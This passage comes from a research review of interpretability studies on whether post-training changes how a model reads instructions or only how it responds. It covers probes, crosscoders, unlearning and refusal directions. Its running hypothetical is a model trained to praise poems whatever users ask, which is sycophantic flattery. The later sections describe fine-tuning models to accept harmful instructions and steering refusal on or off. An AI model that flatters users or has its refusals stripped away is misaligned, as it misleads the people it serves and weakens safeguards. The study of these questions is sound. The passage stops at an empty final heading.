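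Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated the hypothesis in terms of program length. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ a model's weights. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

How much a task requires beyond a pretrained model can be measured by the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when it can use the model. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program with the model but a very long one without it. A program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, so the definition measures all of these on the same scale. It also answers the critics' objection, because a short program may reach a good score even when the best score requires a much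 longer one.

For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2% on school mathematics. Reaching a base model's best score took much larger programs. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, it took about 0.6 megabytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for following instructions, and for SmolLM3 it took about 6 gigabytes for mathematics. The researchers conclude that after post-training, a program of less than a kilobyte is enough for high performance, although their detailed results indicate that longer programs keep helping up to about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes.

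These lengths are upper bounds, since someone may find a shorter program. Post-training also included the training data for both tasks, which could explain part of the drop. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore tested two more tasks to separate out this effect.

A short program shows that little new information was necessary, but not whether training changed the model's reading of instructions or its policy for responding to them. A changed reading, such as "treat requests for an honest opinion as requests for encouragement", is about as short to state as a changed policy, such as "praise poets whatever they ask for", so either could be superficial in this sense.

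### Knowing how and knowing when

Training can also change when a model uses an ability it already has. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a model trained to reason at length before answering. They sorted the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking an intermediate result. For each type, they found a steering vector that made the base model produce that type of sentence.

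They then built a hybrid in which the base model generated the answer. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add. For models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and trained models while steering only about 5–12% of tokens. One 32-billion-weight base model scored 69.5% on school mathematics, its hybrid 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrids perform worse than the base models.

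The hybrids closed only 11% of the gap for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. This kind of training may teach new ways of reasoning, or the vectors may have failed to capture it. The higher figure also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers fitted the vectors to the trained model's own next tokens, which gave the hybrid more than information about timing. Swapping internal states between base and tuned models can test more directly whether they share circuits.

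Sampling a base model many times is a simpler recovery test. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did seem to improve reasoning modestly.

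Other tasks give a different result. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning to find information scored higher with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the outcome depends on whether the base model sometimes produces a whole solution and whether it can carry out the separate steps. In Qu's small experiments, a model that had mastered every step could not always learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. Easy recovery on one task is therefore weak evidence that recovery will be easy on another.

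### Fast compared with what?

A model may relearn something quickly because it was trained on related material. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model never trained on a set of target facts still answered a considerable share of questions about them correctly, apparently because it had learned from similar data. Someone who tested only a model that had undergone unlearning might mistake such answers for evidence that the facts had not been removed.

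Researchers can measure how much faster a model relearns lost knowledge by comparing it with a model that never had that knowledge. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models that had learned German and then switched to another language relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never encountered it. They needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had switched from a third language, so most of the reduction was specific to German.

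Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, studied *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They pointed out that the number of retraining steps needed to recover the knowledge means little without a reliable baseline. Some methods also make retraining slower. So instead of counting steps, they retrained models on some of the supposedly removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set, such as the years of unrelated events. Accuracy on the test facts returned to at least 88% of its original level.

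*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for ordinary fine-tuning. The model answered questions about invented people almost perfectly, but its accuracy on these questions fell to about 10% within 150 steps of training on new people. Retraining on half the old questions brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100%, or to 96% when the retraining began after the new training had ended. The model could not have inferred one invented person's birthday from another's, so the answers must have survived in the weights.

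This design is harder to apply to the poem, because frank reviews of some poems can teach a model something about reviewing others. The right control would be a model pretrained without any criticism of writing, which would be expensive to make.

### When recovery is slow or fails

A behaviour that does not return during training may still be recoverable. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on new facts and tracked its recall of old ones. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered, although the training never repeated them. When the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, recall of the old facts did not recover during training.

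Yet most of them returned when the researchers removed a single direction of change from each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In a simplified model of the process, early training moves the internal vector h of every old fact in the same way:

dh/dt ≈ −α · δ̄

α measures how much the inputs for different facts have in common, and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. This shared shift favours the new answers and hides many of the old ones, but it barely changes the relative positions of the old vectors. A model that still praises poems after retraining could likewise have kept its ability to criticise them.

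Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested unlearned models against models that had a piece of knowledge, had never learned it, or had it in a suppressed form. The suppressed models passed every behavioural test of removal, but probes could still find the knowledge. For one unlearning method, probes suggested that the knowledge was gone, but the models relearned it quickly, perhaps because their weights were still close to the earlier solution. Neither a failed probe nor a slow recovery is enough by itself to show that the knowledge is lost.

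### Which reading comes back

A prompt that gets the model to criticize again may work by supplying an interpretation of the request that the model lacked, as with the prompts that helped gpt-5-nano with implied meaning. Ten frank reviews given as answers to requests for an honest opinion have the same problem, because they show the model what "honest opinion" means. Recovery in these cases shows that the model can still criticize, but not how it interprets the request by default.

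A more selective recovery test could help distinguish a changed policy from a changed reading. A researcher would retrain the tuned model to criticise, using only prompts that ask it to list faults, then test it on "honest opinion". With the earlier numbers, if the original training had changed only the policy, retraining would lower the chance of praise under the critique reading from 0.725 back to 0.2, and praise in response to "honest opinion" would fall from 0.76 to 0.34. If the original training had changed only the reading, the model would already criticise when asked for faults, so retraining would change little and praise in response to "honest opinion" would stay near 0.76.

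The prediction assumes that retraining doesn't change how the model interprets "honest opinion". But the model might learn to treat any request about a poem as a request for criticism, and the rate of praise would then drop under either hypothesis. A rate that stayed near 0.76 would be more informative than a drop, because it would be evidence against a general policy of praise, though not against a policy tied to the words "honest opinion".

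## Evidence from internal activations

Every test so far has inferred how the model understood an instruction from its output, but training can change how the model chooses any kind of output. Researchers can instead measure the model's activations while it processes a request. They then have to establish what the activations represent and whether the rest of the network uses them.

### Moving a probe from one model to another

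The simplest tool is a linear probe. For the poem, a researcher would collect many requests that plainly ask for criticism and many that plainly ask for encouragement. The base model processes each one, and the researcher records the activation vector h at the last token of the request, before any reply exists. The probe then estimates

P(encouragement | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the tool-use test. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probe predicts the labels as well as it can, and the researcher tests it on new requests. The language model itself doesn't change. In geometric terms, w is a direction in the space of activations and b sets a threshold along it.

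To compare the models, the researcher applies the base model's probe to the tuned model and trains a new probe on the tuned model.

If the base model's probe works on the tuned model without retraining, both models represent the difference between requests for criticism and requests for encouragement in much the same way. This alone doesn't favour either hypothesis, because under both, the tuned model can still tell the two apart when the request is plain. Activations for "What is your honest opinion?" are more informative. If they fall on the criticism side in the base model and on the encouragement side in the tuned model, training probably changed how the model understands the request. If they stay on the criticism side but the tuned model responds with effusive praise, it is more likely that training changed only how the model responds.

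If only the fresh probe works, the tuned model still distinguishes the requests but represents the difference in another way, and the change may be trivial. Suppose that, before the S-shaped curve is applied, the base model's probe gives requests for criticism an average score of −2 and requests for encouragement an average of +2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold at 0, it classifies 97.7% correctly. If every score rises by 3 in the tuned model, the same probe classifies only 58% correctly, although the groups are as far apart as before and a threshold of 3 would restore the original accuracy. As with a shift in the criterion, the rise could mean that the tuned model represents every request as more like a request for encouragement, or it could have nothing to do with what users want.

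If even a fresh probe fails, that is weak evidence that the tuned model has lost the distinction. The distinction may survive at another layer or token, or in a form that no single direction captures.

### What a high score leaves open

Activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, so a probe can find patterns that have little to do with its labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to check for this. A researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the probe to predict those labels instead. If the probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its success may be due more to its capacity to memorise than to the language model.

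Another check replaces the activations with random vectors. He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, gave each sentence a fixed random vector, trained a probe on these, and used its score R to correct the score F from the real activations:

corrected score = F · (1 + (0.5 − R) / 0.5)

When the random vectors give R = 0.5 (chance), the correction leaves F unchanged. When R = 0.6, it lowers an F of 0.90 to 0.72. When R is below chance, the corrected score can exceed 1, as it does with F = 0.95 and R = 0.45.

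Neither check catches a probe that has learned to detect the wrong feature in real activations. For example, a probe meant to detect requests for criticism might only detect the word "faults". Random vectors contain no information about that word, so the probe would pass. The researcher would have to test it on requests worded differently, such as "Be as hard on this as an editor would", and on requests like "Please don't list the faults".

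A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied this with OLMo-2 models of 1 and 7 billion weights, comparing each base model with its versions after supervised tuning and after preference tuning. Some of their prompts paired the same adjective with different instructions, asking for either its comparative form or its antonym. They recorded the activations at the instruction's last punctuation mark, before the model reached the adjective, and trained a probe to identify the task from them. The probe was right more than 98% of the time across many rewordings, in both the base and tuned models. This accuracy is less impressive because most ways of asking for an antonym include a word like "antonym" or "opposite".

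To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers replaced the instruction with a filler token and pasted in the activations from the instruction's last token. The right answer moved up in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Pasting in two layers at once had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, so testing one layer at a time would underestimate both. The researchers also traced which attention heads carried information from the instruction to the answer.

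Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that a base model represents the task in much the same way as a tuned model, but that this representation selects the computation that carries out the task only after tuning. If so, a probe could score perfectly on a base model that cannot properly use the representation the probe detects. Their evidence that the representation exists is stronger than their evidence about its use, because they traced the heads only in the smallest models and the pasted activations had some effect in base models too.

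### Grammar before and after tuning

He et al. used probes to separate competence from performance, testing models on minimal pairs, which are two sentences with one small difference that makes one of them unacceptable. Some pairs tested form, such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". Others tested concepts, such as "Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks". The study used 67,000 form pairs in English, 16,000 in Chinese and 8,000 in German, plus 49,340 concept pairs in each language. It covered base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, with 7 or 8 billion weights.

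The researchers measured each model in three ways. They compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. To test form, they asked it which of two numbered sentences was better English, and to test concepts, they asked it questions like "What can absorb shocks?" They also trained a probe on the activations at the last token of each sentence to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

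The probes scored highest and the prompted answers lowest. On syntax, the probes reached 97% and the prompted answers 56.1%, barely better than guessing. For this comparison the probes used the last layer, from which the model computes its output, so the information was still available just before it chose the next token.

Instruction tuning hardly changed the probe scores at any layer. It significantly improved prompted judgements of form, bringing them closer to the probe scores, but left prompted judgements about concepts about the same. He and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves performance but hardly changes competence. Because tuning had so little effect, they compared the three languages using only base models, so their conclusion about tuning appears to rest mainly on English. In every language, the probes did better on form than on concepts.

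The gap between 97% and 56.1% overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled sentences while the language model got a single question and no examples. He and colleagues suggest that probes could provide a ground truth for competence, whereas Hu and Levy would look for competence in the model's probabilities. But some of a probe's accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the model it reads. This objection matters less when comparing base and chat versions, because both had the same kind of probe. However, each model had its own newly trained probe, so the steady scores show only that the information remained equally easy to extract. The two versions could still record it along different directions.

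The larger limitation for the question about the poem is that these sentences are not requests. A model can detect that "Mice was hurting a waiter" is ungrammatical however it interprets "honest opinion". The only kind of request in the experiment was the prompted question, and the researchers did not probe how the models interpreted it. A base model may not have treated "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" as a question about grammar, or it may have understood the question but failed to turn its judgement into a "1" or a "2". Tuning could have improved the answers by fixing either problem.

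### Directions that carry over

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did move probes from one model to another. Their probes separated true statements from false ones such as "The city of Seattle is in France". The direction was simply the difference between two averages,

t = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

and they trained it on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. These are the percentages correct for Llama-3.1-8B and its fully tuned version:

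| Statements tested | Base probe on base model | Tuned probe on tuned model | Base probe on tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's direction did about as well on the tuned model as the tuned model's own direction, and sometimes better. When the researchers added or subtracted the base model's direction inside the tuned model, the answers flipped between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as often as they did with the tuned model's own direction. So the tuned model uses the base model's direction, or something close to it, when it answers, and the probe is picking up more than unused information.

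It is less certain that the direction represents truth. Each prompt began with four statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the activations came from the last token, just before the model gave its own label. Part of the direction may therefore represent the model's upcoming answer of "TRUE". That would be part of the response policy, and it could survive training just as a representation of truth could.

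Du and colleagues found that the direction for refusing harmful requests, by contrast, mostly did not carry over. They left instruction following for later work because it is hard to define and hard to verify in a base model. The same difficulty would arise with the poem. A base model may treat "What is your honest opinion?" as a line in a forum post to be continued, and a probe for what the user wants would then detect little.

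### How tuning changes the processing of instructions

Other measurements suggest that tuning does alter what happens inside the network when it meets an instruction. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared LLaMA with Vicuna, a version of it tuned on conversations with a chatbot. They estimated how much each word x_n of a prompt mattered to each word y_m of the reply:

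I(n, m) = p(y_m | Z_m) − p(y_m | Z_m without x_n)

Here Z_m is the prompt and the reply so far. They used these values to calculate a score for each prompt word, which is higher when the word influences many parts of the reply. On three sets of prompts, the average scores for instruction words were 1.13, 1.56 and 1.34 in Vicuna, and 0.94, 1.27 and 1.18 in LLaMA. The scores were also higher when Vicuna followed the instruction than when it did not. In one example, the prompt asked for the tone of an email. Both models first copied the email, but only Vicuna then analysed its tone.

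Wu and colleagues describe this as learning to recognise instruction words. But how much those words influence the reply depends on how the model responds to the instruction as well as how it understands it. The scores would also rise if LLaMA already recognised the instruction and tuning only made the model act on it more consistently. The models also wrote different replies, which affects the scores. Scoring both models on the same reply would remove that difference, but it still wouldn't show whether tuning changed the model's understanding or only its responses.

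Their analysis of attention heads is more relevant to how the model understands instructions. From the weights, they worked out which pairs of words each head tends to connect, then counted the heads that had gained pairs involving 45 instruction verbs, such as "write" and "classify". In the first eight layers of the LLaMA models, 66% of the heads that had changed for a typical instruction verb had gained pairs, compared with 50% for a typical common verb. In the last eight layers, the figures were 43% and 49%, which is not a reliable difference. More connections to "classify" in the early layers could well change how the model understands a request to classify something. They are weaker evidence about a request for an "honest opinion", because its meaning depends very little on the verb.

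Other studies found larger changes in late layers. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made late-layer activations less similar to the original ones, but only on prompts that called for following instructions. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, put a request such as "Please translate this sentence into German:" in front of ordinary sentences and measured how much the attention among the sentence's own words shifted. The shift was substantial in the base LLaMA models, especially in the early layers, and faded with depth, but in the tuned versions it stayed large in the deep layers. Five random words in front of the sentence did not produce this effect in the deep layers.

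Every layer processes the user's words before the reply begins, so a late layer's activations at the word "opinion" could still be part of interpreting the request. A layer's depth therefore doesn't show whether it interprets the request or applies the policy for responding.

### Instructions and examples

A prompt can convey a task through an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or through examples, such as Japan followed by Tokyo and Chile followed by Santiago. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether both lead to the same internal representation of the task.

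Researchers built a *function vector* for each task. They first averaged each attention head's output at the last token over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then inserted each average into prompts that gave no useful information about the task, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages from the 20 heads that raised it most. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt doesn't indicate what the task is. Across about 50 simple tasks, function vectors built from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

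The models mostly used different attention heads for instructions and examples. The two had 7 of the 20 heads in common in the Llama models with 3 billion weights and 4 in those with 8 billion. The heads specific to instructions were on average several layers deeper than those specific to examples in the base models, but the average depths were almost identical in the tuned models. Tuning did not change how many heads the two shared, or how similar the shared heads' activations were for instructions and examples. Davidson and colleagues infer that tuning did not change the mechanism for learning from examples and developed a different one for instructions.

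Adding the tuned models' instruction vectors to the base models worked nearly as well as it did in the tuned versions for three base models, but had little effect or did slight harm in the two Llama 3.2 models. Where it worked, the base model could evidently perform the task once it had the vector. It lacked a reliable way of getting from the words of the instruction to the vector, so the effect of tuning looks more like a change in how the model reads instructions than a change in its policy for responding. In the OLMo-2 family, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised tuning and again after preference tuning, while the final stage of reinforcement learning added almost nothing.

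This evidence has to be weighed against Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, in which three handwritten rules improved a base model's answers without changing its activations over the request. Function vectors are also a doubtful measure of the model's understanding of a request alone. They are computed at the last token, just before the answer, from attention heads selected because they make the right answer more probable. A vector could therefore encode whether the model will do the task as well as what the task is.

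### One dictionary for two models

A probe finds only the distinction that its labels describe. If training taught the model a category of request that nobody had thought of, researchers would need a method that does not start from labels. A *crosscoder* is one such method. It learns a single dictionary of features for two models and describes the activations of both as combinations of these features:

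h_base ≈ Σ_j f_j · d_j^base

h_tuned ≈ Σ_j f_j · d_j^tuned

The number f_j measures how strongly feature j is active on a given text, and it is zero for most features. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Each feature has one vector for the base model and one for the tuned model. If the base model's vector is nearly zero, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model.

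Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many features which look new are not. Crosscoders of the original kind keep the number of active features low through a penalty:

penalty = Σ_j f_j · (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^tuned‖)

If a concept is present but weaker in the base model, shrinking its base vector to zero can reduce the penalty with a small loss of accuracy. A concept that is equally strong in both models can also be split into two features, one for each model. The penalty doesn't favour keeping it shared, because one shared feature with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of f · (1 + 1) = 2f, and two separate features have a penalty of f + f = 2f. After a split, the tuned model's feature looks like something that training created.

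Minder and colleagues tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. The original kind of crosscoder identified 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model. For each feature, they found the multiple β of it that best explained each model's activations, and computed the ratio β_base / β_chat. This ratio should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a feature equally present in both. To distinguish splitting from shrinkage, they repeated the calculation separately on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and on the part it had missed. Most of the 3,176 features had one problem or the other.

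A crosscoder that drops the penalty and instead keeps only the most active features in each batch of texts largely avoided both problems. Splitting a concept now takes up two of a limited number of places, which discourages splits during training. Some of the features this crosscoder found only in the chat model responded to false information, some to personal questions, and several to different grounds for refusing.

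Features like these could form part of how the tuned model reads a request, but a feature that passes the test may not be a new concept. A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength f_j for both models, so it cannot make a feature active in one model and inactive in the other on the same text. Under the changed-reading hypothesis, both models might have a concept of a request for encouragement, but "honest opinion" would activate it only in the tuned model. The crosscoder would then have to add a feature specific to the tuned model or leave the difference unexplained. A probe is better suited to this case because it scores each model's activations separately.

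Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, point out that narrow training often alters only a few rarely active features. These contribute little to the overall reconstruction, so the crosscoder learns common features instead. The Delta-Crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary to predict the difference in activations, h_tuned − h_base. In ten narrowly trained models, it found features that changed the trained behaviour when the researchers added or subtracted them.

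A model trained only to praise poems might need this version. However, Kassem and colleagues bring out the differences between the two models partly by giving both of them texts containing replies from each. This probably makes features of the replies easier to find than features of the request.

### Preference training and descriptions in words

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, June 2026) compared six methods of preference training on three small models. A probe used the difference between the activations for a preferred answer and a rejected one to predict which was preferred. KTO and GRPO made this prediction easier, while PPO and SimPO made little difference. Direct preference optimisation and ORPO made it harder in two of the three models. The crosscoder results suggested that direct preference optimisation had this effect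 by rotating features that the models shared, and ORPO by weakening the relevant activations.

The probe scores did not track the quality of the models' answers. Linear probe scores for the Llama model fell under both training methods, but direct preference optimisation raised its score on a conversation benchmark slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45 out of 10, while ORPO cut it to 2.12. The experiment also provides little evidence about how models learn to interpret requests, because all three starting models had already been tuned on instructions and the probe was used to evaluate answers.

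Some tools turn activations into words instead of scores. Patchscope inserts an activation into a separate prompt used to make a model describe it. The Activation Difference Lens does something similar with the difference between a tuned model's activations and the base model's, and Kassem and colleagues report that their crosscoder matched its performance. A description could suggest an interpretation that no researcher had thought to label. But a model has to write the description, and training may have changed how the tuned model describes things. Using the base model to describe both models' activations would avoid this problem, provided it can interpret the tuned model's activations.

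## Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Refusal of harmful requests is the most thoroughly studied case in which researchers have separated a model's judgement of a request from its response. A tuned model that answers a harmful request may have missed the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. A judgement of harm counts as part of the model's understanding of the request if it guides several kinds of output, such as refusing the request and answering a question about the request's risks.

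*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified one direction in a model's activations that controls whether the model refuses a request. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represents how harmful the request is. They can't test this assumption with ordinary examples, because tuned models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. A probe for harm and a probe for refusal would therefore give nearly the same scores.

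### Two positions in the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds to close the user's turn. These markers are the same in every prompt, so their activations differ between prompts only because of information that attention carries over from earlier tokens.

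The researchers compared the model's activations at the last token of the instruction and at the end of the prompt. At each position, they checked whether harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused were closer to the refused harmful requests or to the accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, these exceptions tended to be closer to the group that matched them in harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to the group that got the same response, so the activations there already held part of the response policy before the model wrote anything. The same could happen with a tendency to praise poems.

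The harm direction runs from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones, measured at the last token of the instruction. Du and colleagues' direction for true and false statements was calculated in a similar way. A refusal direction similarly runs from accepted prompts to refused ones. In Llama 2 the cosine between the harm and refusal directions was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean that they point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. Moving the activations along one direction therefore barely moves them along the other.

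### The inverted question

Two directions can differ geometrically and still have the same effect on a model's responses. When Zhao and colleagues steered models along either direction, the models refused harmless requests. From refusals alone, the researchers therefore could not tell whether steering along the harm direction had changed the model's judgement or had just triggered a refusal in another way.

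To find out, the researchers added a question after the request: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." Normally, judging a request harmful leads to a refusal. Here it should lead to "Certainly", a word that often begins a helpful reply. If steering along the harm direction merely made refusing words more likely, the model should answer "No". If it made the request seem harmful, the model should answer "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

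| Request | No steering | Steering along the harm direction | Steering along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

The harm direction passes the test. Adding it makes the model refuse when asked to respond to the request and answer "Certainly" when asked to assess it. A general tendency to produce refusing words cannot explain both results. This is also a second-route test, because the same change inside the network affects two different outputs as a changed judgement would.

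The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering along it generally leaves the model's judgement unchanged, because the answer about the cake is still "No". But the answer about the harmful request also becomes "No", which is wrong. Either the steering changed the model's judgement of that request, or the "No" was a refusal rather than an answer. The second explanation is more likely, and the researchers describe this direction as triggering words that mean refusal. But then the "No" about the cake could also be a refusal, so it is poor evidence that the judgement stayed the same.

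Having the model reply "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, with the letters swapped on half the trials, would help distinguish a negative answer from a refusal. A model that could still judge harm would give the correct letter for both harmful and harmless requests. The same ambiguity affects a common shortcut for measuring refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* estimated them from the total probability of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, which is quick but doesn't distinguish declining to answer from giving a negative answer.

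### When training changes the refusals

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The models' responses changed, but the harm signal stayed almost the same. This is the most direct evidence so far that training can change how a model responds to instructions while preserving its understanding of them, because the researchers trained the models to respond differently and measured their judgement of harm separately.

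The result doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model still uses the signal, because a signal can remain in the activations after the rest of the network has stopped using it, as with the probes discussed earlier. Asking the fine-tuned model the inverted question would show whether the signal still guides an answer. The training also removed refusal from models that had already learned it, and the original training that taught them to refuse could have changed their judgement as well as their responses.

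Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed that original training through OLMo-3's released checkpoints. The cosine between the tuned model's refusal direction and a direction that separated the same kinds of request in the base model was 0.155, about twice the upper end for comparable random directions (0.070). Across 13 checkpoints near the end of pretraining, the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the base model was not gradually developing the later refusal signal. Most of that signal arose in further training. Du and colleagues had likewise found that the refusal direction mostly did not carry over from base to tuned models.

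The representation of moral content changed much less. Reblitz-Richardson built it from three sets of texts, including moral stories and fables. Supervised tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees from the base model's version (a cosine of 0.757), and preference tuning and reinforcement learning then barely changed it. A probe identified moral content perfectly at every checkpoint, but perfect scores can't reveal small losses.

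This fits the idea that the model's understanding came mostly from pretraining and that later training added a policy of refusing. However, recognising that a character in a fable is greedy is different from recognising that a user's request is dangerous. The researcher also measured the refusal direction at a chat marker, and the cosine of 0.155 may be low partly because the base model processes those markers differently.

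In exploratory work, Maruyama and Pace tracked harm directions through the training of the same model. Directions from late in pretraining steered the finished model's refusals in the expected way, but only modestly, while directions from any of the tuned checkpoints worked much better. The base model therefore seems to have had part of the harm signal that the tuned model uses. It is hard to say how much, because success was judged by refusals, and a direction could become better at producing refusals without becoming a better measure of harm.

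### The separation in other models

Reblitz-Richardson also found separate harm and refusal signals in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights. The harm signal had a sensitivity (d′) of 5.01. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests form bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the two peaks would classify 99.4% of requests correctly. The cosine between the harm signal and the refusal signal later in the prompt was 0.16.

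This low cosine depends on where the researcher measures refusal. The cosine was 0.977 when both directions came from the last token of the instruction, but Reblitz-Richardson gives this figure little weight because the two directions came from overlapping sets of requests. It was 0.49 when the refusal direction came from the model's written reasoning. Vectors taken at different tokens can also look unrelated just because the network uses different directions at different positions. Cosines are therefore much weaker evidence for two separate signals than the steering results are.

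A fairer comparison takes both directions from the same token. Reblitz-Richardson did this for refusal and moral judgement, using the chat marker just before the reply, and found cosines of 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5. But activations at that marker vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. With so few dimensions, about one in twenty random comparisons gives a cosine above 0.41 in OLMo-3, 0.42 in Qwen2.5 and 0.51 in Llama 3.1. The measured cosines are all below these levels, so there was no detectable link, but only a fairly strong link would have been detectable.

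In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson tested what information models use when deciding whether to refuse. The experiment paired harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones and replaced activations for one request with those for its partner. In OLMo-3, replacing only the part that represented moral content produced 24% of the full effect on refusal, compared with 66% in a matching test of moral judgement. Replacing the harm direction alone produced 33% of the effect on refusal, so refusal seemed to depend on a narrow signal of harm rather than on moral content in general. However, with only 42 pairs, the interval for the difference between refusal and judgement included zero. In Llama 3.1, replacing the moral content produced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% on judgement, so its refusals may use much the same information as its moral judgements.

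The models also differ in how much the harm signal overlaps with moral content. The overlap was moderate in OLMo-3 (0.46) and small in GPT-OSS (0.18). These figures compare harm with moral content, not with refusal, so they don't show whether harm and refusal are harder to separate in OLMo-3.

The result from the inverted question has replicated only partly. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of replies from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. In an initial test on Llama 3.1, it reversed 23%, but it reversed none when the researcher repeated the test and added a random direction of equal size as a control.

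In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in six languages. In a middle layer, the harm directions for different languages were nearly parallel, with average cosines of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. Because the directions are so similar across languages, they are unlikely to depend on particular words. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10.

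Sarvam-30B had answered some of the harmful prompts instead of refusing them. Steering along the harm direction turned 65% of these answers into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction. It turned answers into refusals for only 4% of harmless prompts, which suggests that, at this strength, it reinforced a judgement the model had partly made. Steering worked only if it continued while the model wrote. In a single pass over the prompt, its effect faded within about two layers, so the model may settle on refusing during its reasoning rather than at the end of the prompt.

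Steering along the refusal direction, by contrast, produced at most one refusal in five attempts. Kompella and Mahajan's results therefore support the claim that the harm signal helps cause refusals, but they do not reproduce Zhao and colleagues' finding that the refusal direction triggers refusals by itself.

### Between the refusal signal and the reply

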